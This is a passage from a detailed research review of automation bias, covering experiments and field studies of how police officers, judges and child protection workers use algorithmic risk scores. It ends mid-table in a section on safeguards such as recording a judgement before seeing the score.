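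Some evidence suggests officers knew things the form left out. In the formula based on DASH answers, among calls with the same answers, the odds of a violent repeat were about a third higher if the officer had graded the case high. The officer may have noticed something at the scene, or may just have looked up the abuser's record, which a formula could also use.

Officers' grades were little better than chance in Turner's main sample, which consisted of couples without a recent history. An officer's knowledge should matter most when police have no history with the couple, and about a quarter of the violent repeats in Manchester followed a couple's first call. Officers may have information that the formula lacks, but it helps only if they can tell which of it matters.

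*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions* warns that probation and parole officers may concentrate on information that does not predict what offenders will do. Visible fear may be an example in domestic abuse cases, since it strongly influenced officers but was a weak predictor of recorded harm. Grogger and colleagues, following the criminologist Richard Berk, would accept an override only if it rests on information the model did not have.

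These studies don't show whether officers would follow that rule. They measured how well officers in Manchester and in Turner's force graded cases without seeing a computed score, so we can't tell which scores the officers would have changed.

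## Do police officers show automation bias in experiments?

To find out how a computed score affects officers, researchers have to show people a tool's advice and see how they respond. The easiest response to count is how often people agree with the tool, but agreement alone is weak evidence of the score's effect.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them, and officers change 50 of its answers. If every change corrects an error, 50 errors remain. If officers choose which answers to change at random, about five changes correct errors and 45 introduce new ones, leaving about 140 errors, more than the tool made on its own. Officers agree with the tool in 95% of cases in both scenarios, so the 95% agreement figure often quoted for VioGén does not show whether officers review its answers carefully.

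A low agreement rate is no more reassuring. Officers who changed 300 answers at random would correct about 30 errors but introduce about 270 new ones, raising the total from 100 to about 340.

A sound test of automation bias needs cases where the tool is known to be wrong, because otherwise an officer who follows the tool may be right to do so. Researchers choose cases whose true answer they know, or make the tool give a wrong answer on purpose, and count how often people follow the wrong answer.

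Researchers also need a group that works without the tool. Suppose officers who see a wrong "low risk" score miss 30 out of 100 dangerous cases. If officers without a score miss 28 of the same cases, the cases were hard and the score did little harm. If they miss only 10, the score probably caused about 20 of the misses.

A more direct method is to ask each officer for a judgement before showing them the score, and then see who changes their judgement.

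| Officer's first judgement | Tool's answer | If the officer switches | If the officer doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | A correct judgement is lost | The officer has caught the error |
| Wrong | Right | The advice has corrected the officer | The officer has rejected good advice |

When the officer and the tool agree from the start, researchers learn nothing about deference. Asking officers for their own answer before showing them the tool's can also reduce the bias that researchers want to measure, because it makes officers look at the evidence, which someone who relies on a tool may skip. Researchers therefore still need a comparison group that works without the tool.

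Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, argue that experiments should have two further features. Participants should have other evidence that contradicts the tool, so that they must choose between the two. Some participants should also receive the same advice from a human expert, because people may defer to any confident-looking number, whatever its source. This second comparison is useful for psychology but matters less to a police force, because a victim wrongly rated as low risk is in the same danger whether or not the officer would also have believed a human analyst.

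### From flight simulators to risk scores

Much of the early evidence came from flight simulation studies that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran in the 1990s. Participants had an automated aid and other indicators, which sometimes did not match. Skitka and her colleagues distinguished between the errors of omission and commission described earlier. In 2012 Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed the research and found experimental evidence of automation bias in several fields. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise this work as showing that people defer to a machine partly because they think it is better than they are, and partly because checking it takes mental effort.

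*Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, lists high mental workload as one of the main causes of deference, drawing on a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same review's finding that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied.

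A more accurate tool can still leave fewer errors uncorrected, even if people catch a smaller share of them. If a tool errs in two of 100 cases and people catch neither error, two remain, compared with five if it errs in 20 and people catch 15. But the finding means that a force can't expect its officers to stay alert to rare mistakes just because it has told them to.

Low confidence may also contribute to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues hypothesize that military officers who are well aware of their own limits might rely too heavily on a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. The same could plausibly be true of a new constable at a first domestic abuse call.

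It's unclear how far the older findings apply to police risk assessment. Selten points out that the aids studied in aviation and health care are very reliable and mostly help with simple tasks such as monitoring. But many police tools raise more false alarms than correct ones. Their output is also harder to check, because an officer who doubts a prediction that a man will attack his wife next year has no second instrument to look at, as a pilot does.

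### Dutch officers and a mock escape-route tool

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested serving police officers in the Netherlands in *Just like I thought*. Four local police departments sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers in May 2021, and 124 of them completed at least one of its three scenarios. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

The scenarios were a burglary near the German border, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, the officer read a dispatch report, looked at a map and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

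The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place police would normally prefer. Cash machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway matched professional judgement and the other went against it. For each scenario, the survey randomly gave the officer a recommendation that matched professional judgement or one that didn't, with or without a short explanation. The explanation for the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and for the other place it was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

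Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table shows the average ratings from the 294 scenarios in which officers received a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was 0.38 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62) when the advice went against professional judgement. This estimate allows for most officers having answered more than once. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't trust AI blindly and only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

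The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second is too strong. Officers rated their trust in even the unwelcome recommendations at nearly 5 out of 7, well above the midpoint of 4, and trusted the others somewhat more. This is mild selective adherence, and it may not be a bias. If an experienced officer favours the motorway and a separate system also recommends it, the officer has good reason to be more confident in the recommendation than if they disagreed.

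The link between trust and action was also weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation (calculated from the published coefficient), but the confidence interval ranged from almost zero to about 62%. The link does not show that trust caused the choice. An officer who thought the suspects had taken the motorway would naturally distrust and ignore advice to go elsewhere.

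Explanations raised officers' trust in the advice by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of 0.4 points. A rise of 0.4 would be slightly larger than the estimated effect of matching the officer's view, so the experiment is too small to show that explanations don't matter. It tested only one-sentence explanations, and it measured whether they made officers trust the advice more, which would be a bad result if the advice was wrong.

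The published article leaves out officers' answers to scenarios that showed both places but gave no recommendation. Selten and colleagues excluded these answers, saying they could not be used to test any of the registered hypotheses. They matter for automation bias because they show what officers chose without advice, and therefore how much the advice changed their choices. Selten had used them for this comparison in his thesis.

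In the robbery and stabbing scenarios, officers given no advice clearly preferred the place the researchers had expected them to choose, but in the burglary scenario they split evenly. Across all three scenarios combined, advice that matched professional judgement made officers significantly more likely to choose the expected place, while advice that contradicted that judgement had no significant effect.

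The stabbing scenario was an exception. Only 8% of officers without advice chose the less obvious place, but significantly more did when the system recommended it without an explanation. Selten calls this an apparent effect of automation bias and reports an 84% increase. That would be a rise from 8% to about 15%, which could hardly be statistically significant with an average of two dozen officers in each group, so the real increase was probably larger. The result fits poorly with the claim that officers don't follow advice against their own judgement, because the stabbing was the scenario in which they had a clear judgement to abandon.

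But following the advice may not have been a mistake, because the suspects were imaginary and neither place was the right answer. According to the thesis, researchers can't directly measure these biases in tasks without a known best choice. The survey also showed officers the recommendation without first asking where they would go. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of which advice officers find convincing, but it can't show whether they would catch a tool's errors.

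### Dutch school boards and a teacher's surname

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about people rather than places. They asked participants to act as school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. The first two experiments used members of the public, because ordinary citizens sit on such boards in the Netherlands. The third used civil servants, including some from ministries, local government, defence and the police.

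Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by the school association's personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation.

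The table shows how many participants followed the score by dropping the teacher who scored 4. The figures for civil servants are approximate because they come from the published regression results.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | About 5% | About 8% |

Citizens were about as willing to follow an algorithm as a human expert. Across both groups of citizens, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the human expert. The confidence interval still allows for a modest difference, with about 15% following the algorithm if the figure for the human expert is right. Civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

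In both experiments with citizens, around 80% of participants dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. This is weaker evidence against automation bias than it seems because, as in the police experiment, there was no correct answer to check their choices against. If the score really was 95% accurate, some of these participants may have made the opposite mistake by giving a few critical remarks more weight than a better predictor.

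The second experiment also tested whether people follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and dropped the teacher when the name was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence that people follow both algorithmic and human advice selectively.

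The evidence about algorithms is much weaker than this conclusion suggests. When human experts had produced the score, participants followed it 12.9% of the time for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for the Dutch name. When an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, a gap of one percentage point. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce discrimination. But nearly all of the effect came from participants who thought a human had produced the score. The overall result was also borderline. It was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction, and it stopped being significant when the researchers excluded participants who had not read the task properly.

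Other experiments support selective adherence to an algorithm more directly and involve a decision closer to police work. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict reoffending from details of real arrests. Participants relied more on an algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants barely changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's, even when they knew how accurate it was or had an incentive to be right. Neither set of experiments gave participants other evidence that contradicted the algorithm, which limits what they can show about automation bias.

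The civil servants showed no sign of discriminating against the teacher with the Moroccan name, and were less likely to drop that teacher than one with a Dutch name and the same score. But the survey went out at an unusual time, in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the flagged cases by hand, but the data protection authority found their investigations discriminatory too.

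About a third of the civil servants mentioned this case when the survey asked for an example of algorithms in government. They may have guessed what the experiment was about, or the scandal may have made them more careful. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour the second explanation, which fits the finding that civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were less reluctant to follow the algorithm, and their reluctance was no longer statistically significant. If they are right, publicity about a failure can change how officials treat a score. It is unclear whether such caution lasts. In the scandal itself, human review had failed for years in the way the second experiment was meant to detect.

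### Military cadets and the public

The study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to a sound test, because its questions have known answers and it recorded each person's judgement before they saw the advice. The researchers compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

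Participants had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. They also described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice and couldn't revise their answers.

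In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, performance in the practice rounds and background in AI.

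Some of the public's switching was probably sensible. In the practice rounds, members of the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of how well a person can identify aircraft.

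They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The numbers do not seem to support this. The 702 members of the public each completed five easier rounds, and an AI system advised them in about 45% of these, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The analysis covers 1,592, so it appears to include every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a participant whose first answer was right, and who kept it after the AI agreed, would count as having rejected correct advice.

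The cadets' results suggest the same problem. The AI was right in about half of their 516 rounds, or roughly 260, and the analysis counts 229 of these as rejections of the AI's advice. If the cadets were about as accurate as they were in practice, they would have needed correcting in only about 60 of those rounds. The finding about wrong advice is less affected, because a person who switches to a wrong answer must have had the right one before.

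Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets followed less wrong advice because West Point trains them in decision-making and AI, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was not (4.6%), and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Neither factor had much effect on the public. But in the analysis of wrong advice, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were not significantly less likely to be misled. The two groups also did the task three years apart, and the cadets knew they might one day make such decisions in combat. The result gives police forces a reason to test such training, but doesn't show that it works.

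### From a survey to a shift

There is very little experimental evidence on police officers. The Dutch result comes from 124 officers, less than a third of those who received the survey, and covers only their choice of where to go. That choice is very different from deciding whether a woman is in danger or whether a suspect should stay in custody. None of the experiments with the public, civil servants or cadets fills that gap, although they suggest that people can resist a computer's advice when they see evidence against it.

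Officers on a live shift often don't have the evidence that contradicts a tool's assessment in front of them, whereas survey participants see everything on one screen before they choose. An officer at a domestic abuse call has to ask the neighbours, search the records and notice that the victim stops talking when her husband comes in. Officers may defer to a low score by not doing these things. The Dutch police survey was not designed to test for such errors of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say their study could not assess them. The survey participants also had to choose actively, so the experiments may understate deference to tools that set a default, as VioGén does.

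Workload is another difference. Selten notes that cutting off an escape route demands a quick response in real life, and that a survey can't reproduce this pressure. He kept inattentive participants in the sample because attention checks tend to make people think more carefully than they would at work. This was reasonable, but being distracted during a survey still doesn't put an officer under the same strain as having other calls waiting.

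Participants in these experiments had used the system for only minutes, and longer experience could make officers rely on a tool more or less. After a year with a tool that is nearly always right, an officer may stop checking it, and Selten and colleagues call for research on this. An officer who has seen a year of false alarms may instead stop reading the flags. Real consequences can also increase or reduce reliance. A chief inspector who fears blame may act on a high score he privately doubts, as in Marciniak's interviews, while an officer who has just seen a victim's injuries may find it easier to overrule a low score.

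The force's own rules matter too. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar predictive policing systems in two countries. Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from the system's recommendations.

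## What do judges and child protection workers do with risk scores in practice?

In the experiments, officers, civil servants and cadets saw a tool's advice for a few minutes, in invented cases. Some American courts and child protection agencies have given judges and child protection workers risk scores about real people for months or years, and researchers have tracked the decisions and their consequences. Almost no evidence of this kind exists for policing.

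*Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Automation bias would be a fairly minor worry if police officers behaved like these judges, but officers work under different conditions.

A judge has legal training, usually hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and makes a decision that either side can challenge. Child protection workers have much less time, often only minutes per family, but in the Colorado county described below they decide in teams of about five, led by a supervisor. A police officer at a domestic abuse call often grades the risk alone.

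Some judges' work is closer to that of police desk staff. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges make the first decision about release without a hearing. They log into an online system and read the charges, the police account of the arrest and any criminal history they choose to look up. In cases selected at random, they also see a risk score.

### Kentucky and Virginia

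In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, studied more than a million criminal cases there. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more defendants went free before trial, and that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compare Kentucky with Virginia, argue that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

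Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s. It recommended alternatives to prison for people whose scores were low enough, but judges could disregard the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the score's influence partly by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off.

In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges responded to the score, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, they also found no detectable fall in incarceration.

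Judges departed from the tool's advice partly because they had aims it did not measure. They were systematically lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who knowingly accepts a higher risk for that reason has not misread the score. Other departures are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, race also predicted when judges departed from the advice, with longer sentences for black defendants.

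Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. Virginia's legislature wanted roughly that trade-off, so the judges' discretion worked against the policy even where their reasons were good.

*Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that judges varied greatly in how they used the score, and a survey found them divided about whether it should be used in sentencing at all. A modest average effect could therefore come from a few judges who follow the score closely and many who hardly look at it.

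### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can show more clearly what a score changes. The first in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an actuarial tool used at bail hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), the PSA uses nine facts, mainly about criminal history, along with the defendant's age. It produces a six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about new violence. Further rules turn these results into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

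Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which in effect randomised which ones came to the judge with a PSA. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), assignment lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that decisions followed the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when it was available. But false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without it. The same was true for men and women and across racial groups.

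The null result on errors is better evidence about the PSA's influence than the 70% figure, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. If the two groups were about equal in size and the outcome occurred in about 30% of cases, chance alone could produce a difference of around four percentage points in either direction.

A bigger limitation may be that the trial covered only one judge. Grimon and Mills (2025) say so in *Better Together?*, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi refer to judges in the plural. If Grimon and Mills are right, the trial is good evidence about that judge but weak evidence about others. Randomising by case could also make the measured effect misleading, because seeing the score in some cases may change how a judge thinks about the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how this distorts the result.

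The judge may also have been right to depart from the PSA. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) compared the tool's recommendations with decisions made without it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the recommendations had a higher error rate and more false positives, so following them strictly would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

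### Most judges override badly

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which examined whether judges improve on an algorithm's bail recommendations when they override them. The cases came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

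The question is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those people helps to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people and a judge detains ten of them. If those ten are no more likely to miss court or commit a crime than the other 90, the judge has done no better than choosing ten people to detain at random.

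The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study included only 62 judges, so this group is about six people, and any explanation of why they did better is tentative. Angelova and colleagues also looked at details from case reports that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although this was a weak predictor of how those defendants would behave.

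Both groups had extra information, but they differed in how well they knew which of it mattered. Police officers grading domestic abuse cases had similar trouble judging whether a victim's visible fear mattered.

The results from Dane County and from this city are compatible, because overriding the tool helps more when the tool is weak or the professional is unusually good. An instruction to "use professional judgement" could therefore improve decisions in one court and worsen them in another.

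### When a score offers cover

Judges ignored or overrode risk scores in all these places, but some studies also found strong deference to the scores. Deference tends to occur when following the tool protects the person making the decision.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research, stresses that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. They were therefore responding to the advice itself as well as to the score.

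Albright argues that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they follow the recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, they can point out that the official recommendation was release. This can be consistent with Stevenson's finding that the effects in Kentucky faded, since the two researchers measured different things. A recommendation can sway a judge in close cases without greatly changing the total number of people released. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

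Public scrutiny can also push judges towards severity. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. The judges had the same tool and skills throughout, so the change most likely came from fear of being blamed for a release.

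Judges may also cite a score to justify a decision they already wanted to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. Under pressure from heavy caseloads and public attention, they cited scores selectively to support punitive conditions. In a court file, this selective adherence would look like agreement with the tool.

The clearest case of deference comes from law enforcement. US immigration officers use a risk tool when they decide whether to detain someone, and supervisors review the decision. On 5 June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention far more often. If officers had been exercising independent judgement, they should have begun to override it much more. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, they became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain,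 and supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling officers' release decisions more often.

The officers may have taken the change as a sign that the agency wanted more people detained, rather than as evidence that everyone had become more dangerous. That would be obedience more than misplaced trust in a computer, but either way, people who would have been released under the old version were detained.

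### Wrong scores on the screen

None of these studies tested whether people notice a plainly wrong score. A fault in a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test this.

Call screeners there decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. For a time it miscalculated some facts about a family's history with child protection services, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

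The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were particularly good at spotting reports whose risk the tool had understated, and sent more of these for investigation than other reports with the same displayed score. The investigations tended to support their decisions. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15 but should have scored higher, more than half of those investigated led to services for the family.

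Decisions also seem to have improved after the county introduced the tool. The share of investigated reports that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share linked to a case already open rose from 19% to 23%. The share with neither outcome fell from 63% to 56%. A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, but it gives no sign that a faulty tool was making the screeners' decisions worse.

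This is probably the best field evidence that professionals can avoid automation bias. The screeners could look up the correct family history in their data systems, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary, so they could see that a score didn't fit. They also heard about the current allegation from the caller. If the family history in the records had been wrong, checking it would have confirmed the wrong score.

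The study had no comparison group of screeners who assessed the same reports without a score, so the wrong scores may still have misled screeners in some cases. Errors were measured against the tool's own corrected score, which is itself only an estimate of the danger to a child.

### A score that may have reduced injuries

Grimon and Mills ran the trial that comes closest to testing what a police force would want to know. It ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and involved 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

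Teams met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they could visit only about 30% of them. For about half of households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted whether child protection services would take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The system hid the scores for the other households, even if someone reported the family again.

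The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with services and left out the new allegation. Managers trained workers to treat the score and the allegation separately. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and would probably score low. The team should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and would score high. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

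Grimon and Mills then used hospital records from across the state to see what happened to the children.

| Hospital outcome | Effect of giving workers the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Urgent or high-priority admissions | 13% lower | 0.112 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 16% lower | 0.585 |

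The fall in injuries would be a large benefit from showing workers a risk score, but it is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer injury admissions to about 2% more. The effect on the combined index is just significant at the 5% level, but Grimon and Mills had not specified that index in advance. They had specified the six outcomes that make it up, all of which moved in the right direction.

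For 11% of the children whose teams should have seen a score, the workers tried to look it up but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the control group, which makes it more believable that seeing the scores had a real effect.

The score helped even though workers did not investigate more families overall, or investigate children with high scores more often than before. With or without the tool, a child's score had almost no relationship to the team's decision. Anyone who judged the trial by how often workers agreed with the score would have concluded that workers ignored it.

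Grimon and Mills argue that the workers used the score to direct their attention. It summarised a history they would otherwise have had to piece together from records, leaving more time to discuss the new allegation. Meeting notes suggest that teams with the score talked more about family structure and recent changes. Investigations shifted towards children who later came to harm and away from healthier ones, with the gains concentrated in complicated cases. Further simulations suggest that automatically investigating the children with the highest scores would have worked less well.

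The trial also offers some evidence on race. Without the score, black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that level, but with it the rates were similar. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm to the black children whom workers did not investigate. However, the sample included only 170 black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so that one child would change the rate by more than four points.

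A similar trial elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, found slightly shorter discussions and some change in who was investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was also too small to measure harm to children, so the Colorado result still needs to be replicated.

### Would police officers respond like judges?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is somewhat more reassuring than their evidence justifies. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, and nearly all the studies are American. They rely heavily on the Dane County trial, which may have involved a single judge. They cite neither Albright's work nor the study of immigration officers, both of which suggest deference.

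Even the word "modest" is open to question. The review describes a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies as finding small reductions, but the meta-analysis found 37% lower odds of incarceration where courts used risk tools. If half of defendants had gone to jail before, about 39% would go with the tools in use. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

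Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias either, and none of the court studies directly checked whether judges followed wrong recommendations. The evidence from screeners in Allegheny County is better, but they had access to the correct records.

Speed alone does not seem to cause deference to the score. The Colorado teams spent minutes on each family and apparently used the score well. But one member could search the records while another took notes, and everyone had to agree before the team acted. An equally rushed police officer working alone has to do both tasks and may skip the search. The closest police equivalent to the Colorado meeting is a specialist team's daily review of domestic abuse reports, not the first officer's visit to the home.

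Professionals mostly ignored risk scores where they could easily depart from them and the decision had aims besides preventing crime, as in Kentucky and Virginia. A custody officer who must weigh a suspect's liberty, the needs of an investigation and the risk of reoffending is in a similar position. The quality of overrides varied most when judges worked alone and chose their own reasons for departing from the algorithm. Officers who overruled HART in Durham would also have worked alone and chosen their own reasons.

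Deference to the tools was more common where people feared blame or faced pressure from supervisors, and police officers face both. The behaviour of judges facing election suggests that fear of blame, which a chief inspector described to Marciniak, can change decisions quickly. Supervisors do not always increase deference, since the Allegheny screeners overrode wrong scores even when they needed approval. In the immigration agency, supervisors pushed in the same direction as the tool, and officers who disagreed with it were less likely to prevail.

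It is harder to predict what an officer will do with a low score. Fear of failing to prevent a death should encourage the officer to raise it. But the judges Albright studied became more lenient when they could put part of the blame on a recommendation, and a "low" rating can protect a police officer in the same way. Raising the score also creates work for a unit that may already be overstretched. Deferring to a low score is more dangerous than deferring to a high one for a victim like Lobna Hemid in Spain, whom the police sent home after a low score. No field trial has yet measured how often police defer to low scores.

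## Which safeguards help people catch a tool's errors?

A good safeguard helps officers correct more of a tool's mistakes without making them reject more of its correct answers. Researchers have tested several safeguards, but mostly on volunteers doing short online tasks, so police forces have to judge how far the results apply to their own work.

### When a person improves on the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured how well people did alone, with an AI system's help, and how well the system did alone. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

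The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One research team found both patterns using the same design for two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
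| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In domestic abuse work in Manchester, the formula based on police records beat the officers' grades, so officers may not know when to overrule it. A force that simply showed officers the score might therefore do worse than the formula alone. However, results varied widely between experiments, and in the hotel and bird tasks people and AI judged the same material. A police officer may have information the formula lacks, such as a threat that the victim mentioned ten minutes ago.

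Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest giving people and AI separate parts of a decision. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this, too few for a clear result. The Colorado child protection teams worked somewhat like this, since the score summarised a family's history while the workers focused on the new allegation.

### An answer before the score

A force can make officers record their own grade before they see the tool's score, so that they can compare the two. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

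Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online participants. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. Results for these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

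| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
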